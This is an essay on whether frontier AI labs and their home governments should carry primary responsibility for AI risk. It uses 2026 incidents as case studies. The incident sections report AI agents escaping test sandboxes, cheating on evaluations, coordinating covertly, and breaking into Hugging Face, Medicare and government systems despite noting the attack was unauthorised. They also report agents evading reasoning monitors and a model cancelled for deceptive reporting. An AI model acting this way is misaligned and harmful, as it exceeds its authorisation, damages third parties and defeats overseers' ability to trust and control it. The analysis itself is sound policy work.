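# Should frontier AI labs and their home governments bear primary responsibility for AI risk while no international regime exists?

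## What does it mean to make labs and their home governments primarily responsible?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write, program, analyse data and increasingly carry out tasks on computers by themselves. A small number of companies, known as labs, train them. No binding agreement between states limits what the labs may build. One proposal is that the labs and the governments of the countries they work from should carry the main responsibility for the dangers until states agree on something better. How sound this is depends a good deal on what "responsibility", "home" and "main" mean, and people who argue about it often use these words differently.

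### The labs and the risks

Any list of frontier models goes out of date within months. In May 2026, Sexton's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (2026) listed seven: five from US companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), one from Mistral in France and one from DeepSeek in China. Cost is one reason so few companies are on the list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The hardware is also concentrated. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the US share of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75% and China's at 15%.

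Lawmakers need a more precise boundary than "most capable", because the boundary determines which companies owe duties. Most of them count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26. At least 30 models had passed the lower threshold by June 2025, Sexton reports, and probably only a handful had passed the higher one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, uses capability instead of a fixed threshold. It counts agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) and robots as frontier AI when they run on frontier models. That definition would include many companies that never trained a frontier model. The argument about labs and home governments concerns the few companies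 that train these models.

The risks at issue are misuse, accidents and loss of control. Misuse is deliberate. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. An accident happens when a model fails at a legitimate task someone gave it. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

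Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, along with ordinary accidents, and reserve their third category for effects on society at large, such as lost jobs. For questions of responsibility, it seems better to treat loss of control separately. The usual remedies for an accident are to withdraw the product, repair it and compensate the victims, but these work only if somebody can still switch the product off. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities to cause a loss of control, but their evidence predates December 2025, and AI has advanced a long way since. By July 2026, the scientists on the United Nations panel had reported that AI systems in laboratory tests had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that nobody had reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

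### Which government is a lab's home government?

A lab's home government is the government of the country where the lab is based and whose courts and agencies can compel it to act. For most labs, one country meets both conditions. A home government's orders to a lab can also affect people abroad. In June 2026, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked people without US citizenship from using two models made by Anthropic, a US lab.

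Google DeepMind's home government is harder to identify. The lab was founded in London in 2010 and has its headquarters there, but Google, now a subsidiary of the US corporation Alphabet, bought it in 2014. British courts have power over the lab's people and offices in London, while the US government has power over its owner, which pays for the chips and runs the products through which most people use the models. CSIS notes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, has an agreement to evaluate Google DeepMind's models before release, and similar agreements with Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreement suggests that the lab treats the US government as one it has to deal with, but it is weak evidence of who could force the lab to do anything, since the testing is voluntary.

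Data centres also make it harder to say which government is a lab's home government. A lab can train a model in one country and run it in several, and US companies are building large data centres abroad. The host country controls the land, permits and power supply, and could shut a data centre down. But a lab with a copy of the model elsewhere would lose computing power but still have the model. Subsidiaries raise a similar problem. If a US lab sells to Europeans through an Irish company, an Irish court can reach that company's contracts and bank accounts, while the lab still decides in California what to train.

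A workable test for a lab's home government is whether it could order the people who decide on training and release to stop, and enforce that order. OpenAI and DeepSeek each clearly have one such government. Google DeepMind arguably has two, which gives each government a reason to leave oversight of the lab to the other.

### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose a lab in country A trains a model and sells access to it over the internet. A software firm in country B builds an agent on the model, and a hospital in B uses the agent to maintain its patient records. While trying to repair a fault, the agent wipes the records and their backups. Surgeons postpone operations, and a patient receives a drug she is allergic to. Who is responsible?

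The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought that questions like this conflate several kinds of responsibility. He illustrated them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer analyses in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard (role-responsibility). He got drunk and was responsible for the loss of the ship (causal responsibility), though he blamed the winter storms, which can also be responsible in this sense. Doctors considered him sane and so responsible for his actions (capacity-responsibility). The courts held him responsible for the deaths (liability-responsibility, which Hart divided into legal and moral kinds).

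The causal sense of responsibility is of little help in the hospital case. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) suggest a standard test, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The lab's training of the model, the software firm's decision to let the agent delete files, and the hospital's decision to keep its backups where the agent could reach them all pass. The test doesn't rank these causes, so causation alone cannot determine who is primarily responsible.

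Role-responsibility, which consists of the duties that go with a position, matters more here. Porter and colleagues hold that institutions can bear such duties, both legal and moral, while an AI system can only have tasks. The lab's position as maker of the model plausibly brings a duty to test for destructive behaviour. The government of A wrote no code and sold nothing, so any duty it has needs a different basis. The legal scholar Peter Cane argues that the role-responsibility of public institutions rests on authority and power, not on physical or mental capacity. On that view, the government of A has duties here because it can give the lab orders.

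The hospital's lawyers will care about liability, which requires a court with power over the lab. Capacity, in Hart's sense, means understanding, reasoning and self-control. Porter and colleagues assume that the people who make up an institution have it. Policy writers use "capacity" differently, to mean staff, computers and expertise. A regulator's officials can be rational and still not know how to evaluate a frontier model. According to the United Nations panel, most countries are in that position, including many rich ones.

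Philosophers also distinguish prospective responsibility, which concerns the duties somebody has from now on, from retrospective responsibility, which concerns praise and blame for what has happened. Prospective duties are often shared. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, the doctor must prescribe the right drug and the patient must take it correctly. The distinction matters for AI because blame is harder to justify where control is missing. As van de Poel and Sand observe, people commonly assume that nobody can be responsible for what they cannot control, though it remains open what kind of control each kind of responsibility requires. If the lab in A could not have predicted that its model would wipe the backups, it may have a decent excuse for that failure. But it had full control over whether to release a model whose behaviour it could not predict,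 and a prospective duty can attach to that decision.

Accountability is a further requirement: a lab or government must explain its conduct to someone who can impose a consequence. It goes beyond what the legal philosopher John Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, considers the basic form of responsibility, which is a person's ability to answer for what she did with a justification or an excuse. Gardner argues that Hart gave too much weight to blame and its consequences. If the lab in A publishes a frank account of the accident on its website but nobody can act on it, the lab has explained itself but remains unaccountable. James Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, makes this complaint about the voluntary accord that technology executives signed at the White House in September 2026, which names no public authority to receive reports or impose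 sanctions.

### What "primary" adds

Primary responsibility is the duty to act first, and to answer first if things go wrong. Others still have duties of their own. In the hospital case, the software firm still has to limit what its agent may delete, the hospital still has to keep a backup out of the agent's reach, and the government of B still has to set security standards for its hospitals. These residual duties grow when whoever should act first fails to. If the lab keeps quiet about the fault, officials in B have to warn other hospitals themselves, with less information and later than the lab could have done.

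A proposal written for the World Internet Conference would divide duties according to each actor's real control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications, its access to information and its ability to respond. Applied strictly, this makes the lab primarily responsible for faults in the model, because nobody further down the chain can retrain it, and a hospital primarily responsible for its own backups. Each actor is then primarily responsible only for particular tasks, so the argument from control is not enough to make labs and home governments primarily responsible across the board.

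The division of duties is also meant to be temporary, ending when an international regime exists. A regime here means a set of rules that states have agreed to, that bind them, and that include some way to check compliance. Several existing bodies and agreements meet part of this definition. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a forum for governments, neither of which can give a state orders, and public testing bodies from several countries run joint evaluations. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include safe AI development, but founding it does not limit what labs in the member countries may train. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does bind the states that ratify it, but it deals mainly with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and leaves each state much freedom in how it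 treats private companies. Analysts at Chatham House, a London think tank, attribute the lack of a full regime to the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. In their account, the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home if it chose to, and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the trained parameters) and training processes.

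### Four positions

Four answers to the question of who should come first are in circulation, and the hospital brings out where they part.

People who would put labs first argue that the lab in A understands its model better than anyone and can change it or suspend the service within hours. In their view, the lab should have tested for this kind of failure before release. After the failure, it should warn every customer with a similar agent, fix the fault and offer compensation, without waiting for an order. Tom Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, objects to leaving matters there, and the hospital case shows one reason someone might object. If the lab decides that the software firm was at fault and does nothing, nobody has the job of overruling it under a pure version of this position.

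Making home governments primarily responsible fills that gap. An agency in A sets the tests a model must pass, investigates when something goes wrong and can order the lab to withdraw the model. Sexton makes a similar argument for the United States, that only the federal government can guarantee compliance with a single standard across state and national borders, which frontier models routinely cross. But the injured patient lives in B, and officials in A answer to people in A, some of whom profit from the lab. B probably lacks the expertise to check what those officials tell it.

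Under a joint arrangement, the lab would test and report, and the government would verify and punish. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role. That disagreement matters when the lab refuses to cooperate, because the government must then have the power to compel it. While the lab cooperates, the hospital sees little difference between joint responsibility and labs-first. Sharing responsibility also creates what Porter and colleagues, following earlier writers, call the problem of many hands, where having many contributors makes it extremely hard to trace responsibility fairly to any one of them. Unless the lab and the government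 of A have agreed beforehand which of them tells the hospital what went wrong, each may assume that the other has done it.

The last position puts international rules first. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, has called for "a coordinated international and democratic approach", as quoted in *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Under such rules, B would have helped to write the tests, and A would owe B a warning and an honest investigation. No other position gives B a formal say before anyone gets hurt. But the rules do not exist on the night the records vanish, so supporters have to say what should happen in the meantime. Some could ask labs to hold back their most capable models until states agree. Others could accept national duties as a stopgap, and would then differ from the home-governments-first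 camp mainly over whether the stopgap brings a treaty closer or reduces the pressure for one. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned in July 2026 that governments and people will have less say the further AI advances without shared rules. His advice to governments, reported by UN News (2026), was "do not wait", which supporters of national action could also quote.

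## When AI agents got into outside systems in 2026, who acted?

In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into computer systems they had no permission to enter. The labs were training or testing the agents at the time, mostly with safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. These incidents are a fairly clear test of who takes responsibility in practice because no customers were involved, unlike in the hospital example, where the software firm and the hospital had both made mistakes of their own. The labs chose the models and the tasks, and they either built the test environments or hired a contractor to build them.

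### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a New York company, runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems while trying to cheat on a test. The test measured hacking ability by having agents attack practice software, and 198 of its 898 tasks were ones no OpenAI model had solved. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere. OpenAI had meant them to work alone and offline, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to leave messages for one another on an internal service and to reach the internet. The Irish Times' *Report finds 700 ‘rogue’ OpenAI agents worked together on hack* (2026) puts the number of agents at up to 700. Some of them wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised but carried on, while a few refused to take part.

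OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board and accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the security team took the compromised service offline and closed some of the gaps. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of Hugging Face's live infrastructure, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

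Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026) recounts that the company described an autonomous AI system, but nobody had yet traced that system to OpenAI. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. The lab connected the two events on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and went public a day later. So the victim gave the first public warning, and OpenAI did not understand what its agents had done until nearly eight weeks after its staff saw the first signs.

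That delay counts more heavily against OpenAI because it already had a tool that might have shortened it. OpenAI was monitoring its agents' written reasoning in many training runs but had not extended the monitoring to these tests. It estimates that the monitors it uses now would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The labs-first position expects the lab to act first, and OpenAI did not, although it could have.

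OpenAI did better once it knew, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised its collaboration, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The public waited longer for an explanation. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the victim's detailed account with OpenAI's short one, and OpenAI's full technical report came out only on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis the same day, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period covers the break-in but leaves out the sightings in May, the decision on 27 June to let the test run, and most of the following week, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own network. Outsiders therefore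 depend mainly on OpenAI's word for who knew what and when.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the information never reached the leaders who handled the July outage, who did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. That is a different failing from hearing a warning and overruling it, though the result for Hugging Face may have been no better. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI by mid-August, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists others, but their departures alone are not evidence that anyone had ignored them.

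### Medicare

In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent was doing an ordinary research task on medical spending early on 19 June. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament in November.

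OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. It told nobody in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 in the morning, and nobody read it until the following afternoon. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September. News of the incident took nine days from the date of the email to reach the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

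Both sides were slow, but OpenAI was much slower. It sent the email 83 days after the breach, and the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI can fairly say that it did not know about the breach for some of the 83 days, but it has less of an excuse for the last 29. Its choice of address also matters, because a company that has broken into a government's health portal could be expected to contact someone there by phone.

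Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach around 24 September. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), he said the intruder was not believed to have reached any personal information at that stage, which matched what OpenAI had told the agency. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that he also criticised the company's response. Government staff had privately worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready to.

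### US government websites

A day or so later, OpenAI announced that its agents had visited US government websites in ways it had not expected. The agents had read data from the Census Bureau and public information on two sites run by the financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI found no sign of a compromise at the regulator.

Transluce, an independent research lab that evaluates AI, also investigated. It found that agents apparently from OpenAI had made a crude attempt to hack a website belonging to the Education Department's civil rights office, according to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026). The attempt failed, and the department said it found no effect on its site or databases. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at websites in five states, though it could not clearly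 attribute all of it to OpenAI. It had come across traces of the agents on the open web and took them to OpenAI.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, reports that former officials had warned in August that AI agents could accidentally intrude into government systems. The home government therefore had some notice of the danger, and this time its own systems were the target, but the news still came from the lab and an outside research group. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*, describes a similar allegation involving an international body, in which the activity intensified over three months.

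### Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own hacking tests for incidents. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all such tests the same day, and had identified three break-ins by 24 July. It notified the three organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its Claude models were told to break into fictional companies and were wrongly told that they had no internet access. A mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

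In one case, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it put malicious software on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the credentials it obtained there to get further into the company's systems. In the third, a research model compromised an unrelated company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

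Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without the lab's search, they might never have known. This is the best evidence in the series for making labs act first. Anthropic notified the victims three days after identifying the incidents, much faster than OpenAI acted in Australia.

Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while gathering material for METR, and these included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. It also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, reasoning that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. By September Anthropic thought that Claude had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet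 was real, and that in the malicious-software case it behaved much the same even when researchers edited the transcript to make a simulation look less likely. The lab blamed the earlier error on its wish to disclose quickly. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than the one it had with OpenAI. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and staff may share confidential information with it.

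Meta's incident became public through a leak. On 6 August, the news site The Information reported that a Meta model had breached another company during a test and altered its internal systems. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, attributed this to people familiar with the matter. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026) the same day. It is unclear whether Meta would have announced it unprompted.

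Irregular, a San Francisco security contractor, worked on Meta's test and all four of Anthropic's. This is a small-scale case of the problem of many hands. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is roughly what a lab with primary responsibility would have to do. The table compares how the incidents came to light and what followed.

| Incident | Who noticed | Who made it public | Who was affected | What the lab did | Official response |
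|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face; OpenAI staff saw early signs in May | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | Hugging Face (US) and at least one other service | Stopped the tests, quarantined the main model, delayed training | US state attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep documents |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Australia's prime minister, about 24 September | Services Australia (Australia) | Emailed the agency on 10 September and offered a briefing | Australian taskforce and rapid review |
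| US government websites | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Transluce, 25 September | Federal agencies and possibly state ones (US) | Continued its review and notified organisations | The Education Department checked its systems |
| Anthropic's four cases, from January | Anthropic, in July and August | Anthropic, 30 July and September | Companies that Anthropic did not name in July | Stopped hacking tests, told victims, brought in METR | White House talks on voluntary testing |
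| Meta | Meta did not say at first | The Information, 6 August | One unnamed company | Confirmed the report | A US senator's letter; the same White House talks |

### How many incidents stay hidden

Almost everything known about these cases comes from labs that searched their own logs and published what they found, so comparisons between labs are unreliable. A lab that searches hard will find more incidents and look worse than one that never looks, and a lab that has reported nothing may have been careful or may not have looked. The total is also a minimum, because labs may have missed incidents or not published them.

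Outsiders found some of the activity. Hugging Face caught its intruders, Transluce found traces on public websites, and someone talked to a reporter about Meta. But two victims in Anthropic's cases noticed nothing, and the Medicare breach went unreported for almost three months. Searching harder may not be enough. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts, the monitors missed the malicious-software case because Claude's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. If future models are better at giving innocent explanations for what they do, such searches will miss more.

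The incidents also skew towards tests, in which the labs ran the models without the protections they put on commercial products. OpenAI and Anthropic both found that those protections would have blocked or flagged much of the behaviour. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how labs manage models internally than of the risk to an ordinary customer. Internal management arguably matters more to the question of responsibility, because nobody outside the lab can see it.

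### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI imposed several restrictions on itself. It stopped some work with frontier models immediately after the Hugging Face incident. It later put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it monitors. Staff are supposed to pause that activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false.

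In early August OpenAI slowed development of Astra, a model that had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, after concluding that it might have critical hacking abilities. A White House official said that the lab had "voluntarily informed the administration" (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Later that month it cancelled the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, by then its head of safety systems, said that the new model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within the authorised scope of a task and one of truthfully reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar,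 *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026).

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of self-restraint than the training pause. The pause followed a public embarrassment, and almost any company would have done something in response. The lab found the problem with Astra in internal testing, before the model reached customers, and gave up a product it could have sold.

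Still, OpenAI decided what counted as too dangerous, how long to wait and when to start again. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and said that what matters is whether labs give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. There is some reason to doubt that they will do so by choice. Anthropic had committed to pause training if a model became more capable than the company could control, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026.

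### What governments did

US officials responded in August mostly with questions and invitations. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that a group of Republican state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach, and that the White House had invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google to discuss a new voluntary framework for cybersecurity testing. Alabama's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident an "AI lab leak". The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta to ask when it had detected the activity, when it had told the organisations involved, and whether the test's design had encouraged the behaviour.

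None of these steps carried a penalty, though penalties may still follow. Prosecutors often ask a company to keep its documents before they decide whether to investigate, and private parties can bring their own lawsuits. The White House Accord of 29 September added promises but no sanctions. During the months when the agents were active and the labs were working out what had happened, the home government mainly received the information the labs chose to share.

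Australia set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. Australia had a stronger motive to act than Washington but much less power over OpenAI's decisions.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI's models were also involved in incidents at the institute, which the lab said happened under "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use", as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. The institute deserves credit for disclosing its own failure, but the case complicates the idea that governments can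 simply check what labs do, because checking means running dangerous models, and a government that runs them takes on some of the lab's duties.

In September, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the Hugging Face incident. In its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Yoshua Bengio identifies three conditions that had occurred together for the first time outside a laboratory: an agent with a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control. It offered two readings of the evidence, which have different implications for who should be responsible. The first is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. A lab can correct that by itself, and its home government can inspect the lab to confirm the correction. The second, which the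 panel considers more serious, is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they are doing. In that case, a lab could follow the best available practice and still lose control of its agents, and some of the damage could fall on countries that had no say in whether it ran them.

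## Why give the responsibility to labs and home governments?

OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about a break-in, and US officials met the summer's incidents mostly with letters and invitations. It may seem odd to want a lab and a government with that record to carry the main responsibility. People who do want this argue, roughly, as follows:

1. Somebody in particular must have the duty, because people pass around a duty that belongs to everybody.
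2. Labs know the most about their models, control them directly, create the risk and profit from it.
3. Only a home government can inspect a lab, give it orders, fine it or close it.
4. Labs and home governments can act within months, while treaties take years.
5. A duty that nobody can enforce protects nobody, so duties should fall where somebody can enforce them.

If these arguments are all correct, labs and their home governments should be the first to act on AI risk and the first to be held accountable for it until an international regime exists. Some of the arguments are better supported than others.

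### Knowledge, power and speed

The political philosopher David Miller argues in *Global Justice and Climate Change* (2008) that the duty must fall on somebody in particular. If preventing climate change is up to human beings collectively, each person can excuse himself by leaving it to someone else. Miller would assign duties to states and let each state divide the work among its citizens. He thinks direct targets for individuals would fail because everyone would be tempted to exceed his own and no agency could stop him. The AI equivalent would be to tell every hospital and software firm to protect itself from faulty models. Many of them should do that anyway, but they can't fix the fault by retraining the model.

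Even critics of the labs accept that the labs know the most about frontier AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group that wants binding rules, agrees in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the deep technical expertise is inside the labs. The labs also control who can use their models. Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public without a government order and gave access to around 40 technology firms and some selected institutions, according to a 2026 commentary in UN Today, a magazine for international civil servants.

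Labs have less certain control over what a running model does. OpenAI's agents used an improvised message board for weeks before the lab's leaders understood what was happening. Even if a lab knows more about its models than anyone else, it may not know enough to control them.

One alternative to having home governments supervise the labs is to rely on volunteers. Miller (2007), in *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, considered leaving the protection of people in other countries to voluntary groups such as Oxfam and concluded that they could not do it alone. They cannot stand up to a state that is itself the abuser, they reasonably pull out when the danger gets too great, and they answer to few people besides their members. Independent AI researchers similarly lack power over labs. When OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine seven days of a much longer episode, the two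 organizations could not demand the rest.

While a lab is training and testing its agents, its home government is almost the only government with power over it, because there is not yet any sale for a foreign regulator to block. The break-ins of 2026 happened at this stage. "Only a home government" is still too strong as a general claim. Foreign governments have more power than volunteers, since a country can fine a lab that sells there or ban its products.

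A home government can also act quickly. According to ARI, US officials in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme, though Congress had passed no frontier AI law to create one. By comparison, the UN General Assembly set up its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and governments first met there for discussions eleven months later. The UN Today commentary gives two reasons to expect a full treaty to take much longer: states with competing interests would have to agree, and verification is close to impossible for a technology so difficult to define and measure. It calls national rules only "hard", because a government would have to rebuild them every few years.

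### Who can enforce what?

A duty can protect people even if nobody can enforce it. On its own initiative, Anthropic searched its logs and, within days of finding the break-ins, told the victims it could reach. Miller also rejects the idea that only coercion makes states cooperate, and expects them to keep a fair agreement as long as they can see others keeping it. Still, people are probably safer relying on a duty somebody can enforce, especially when the duty is expensive to carry out.

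Even the modest claim creates a problem for giving responsibility to home governments. US courts and agencies can enforce a lab's duties, but it is unclear who can enforce the US government's duty to people in Australia. In *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* (2002), the philosopher Thom Brooks raised this problem with Miller's account of states' duties, arguing that no international mechanism makes the responsible state act.

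Proponents can answer that a government which protects its own people from a frontier model will usually protect foreigners as well, because it is the same model. The argument is weaker for risks that fall mainly on foreigners. Miller thought that citizens might well agree to mutual aid after natural disasters, since any region could need help one day and the burden on each is moderate, but would be much more reluctant to commit in advance to military intervention in other people's civil wars. As with disaster aid, Americans have a self-interested reason to support protection against an AI agent that breaks into computer systems, because they are as exposed to it as anyone. But American voters have little such reason to insist that Washington deal with a model that gives dangerous medical advice only in Swahili, just as they have little reason to commit to intervening in a distant war.

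### Cause, fault, capacity and community

Being able to act is one of several reasons for having a duty. David Miller's *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001) is about remedial responsibility, a special obligation to put a bad situation right that one does not share equally with everyone else. Miller distinguished several grounds for it: having caused the situation, with or without being at fault; being morally to blame for it; being able to fix it; and belonging to the same community as the victim.

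These grounds can assign responsibility to different people. Collins (2016) illustrates this in *Distributing States' Duties* with a team of mountaineers, one of whom gets hurt. If the injury is serious, perhaps the strongest climber should help him down, in case he needs carrying. If it is slight, his closest friend might be the better choice, and if someone caused the injury, perhaps she should go, to make up for it. If the person who caused it is also his sister and an excellent climber, the grounds together make her the clear choice. Collins uses a later version of Miller's list, which also includes benefiting from the situation.

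Brooks's *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations* explains community ties with Miller's example of a missing child. Anyone nearby has a reason to join the search, but her parents have an additional one. Miller thinks compatriots also have an additional reason to help each other, provided that foreigners still get what they are owed.

The Medicare breach shows how the grounds apply to AI.

| Ground | OpenAI | United States | Australia |
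|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | Ran the agent that broke in | No direct part | Ran a portal with a weakness |
| Moral fault | Reported the breach late | Only if it should have had stricter rules | Left the warning unread for a day and was slow to pass it on |
| Capacity | Can stop its agents and search its logs | Can give OpenAI orders | Can repair the portal |
| Benefit | Gains from the research | Gains tax revenue and influence | Gains little beyond use of the products |
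| Community | No special tie | Tied to its own residents | Tied to the people whose insurance scheme it was |

OpenAI ranks first on causation and fault, and near the top on capacity. The case for the United States rests almost entirely on capacity, with some support from benefit. Australia ranks first on community ties, but it was the government with the least power over the lab.

So the lab's duty and the home government's duty rest on different grounds, and the government's are weaker. Collins suggests that we can perhaps ask people to bear heavier burdens for a duty that comes from their own wrongdoing than for one that comes only from their ability to help. If so, a lab might have to accept some burdens that a home government could refuse. Because the government's duty depends on its capacity, the US government would also have less of a special duty if Australia learned to test frontier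 models itself, or if a lab moved its training abroad.

When several grounds for bearing a cost apply, Collins proposes dividing the cost among the grounds by weight, then dividing each portion among the parties according to how far that ground applies to each. The method is for members of a single group, such as the citizens of a state, but the same arithmetic works for a lab and its home government. If fault counts twice as much as capacity, only the lab is at fault, and the two have equal capacity, the lab bears all of the two-thirds assigned to fault and half of the third assigned to capacity. That gives the lab about 83% of the cost and the government 17%. If capacity instead counts twice as much as fault, the government's share doubles to 33%, but the lab still bears more, at 67%.

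Nobody has established how much weight each ground for assigning responsibility should get. Brooks notes that Miller ranks no ground above the others and offers no algorithm for settling disputes, so people have to rely on their intuitions. Brooks objected in 2002 that a state that caused harm could therefore escape the duty to repair it. Similarly, if capacity got too much weight in AI cases, a richer government could end up paying to repair damage that a lab's agents caused.

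Miller's theory is also about situations that have already gone wrong. Before an accident, there is no harm to trace to anyone, so capacity and the lab's role in creating the danger matter more. This helps the case for home governments, whose main advantage is that they can prevent accidents.

### States protect, companies respect

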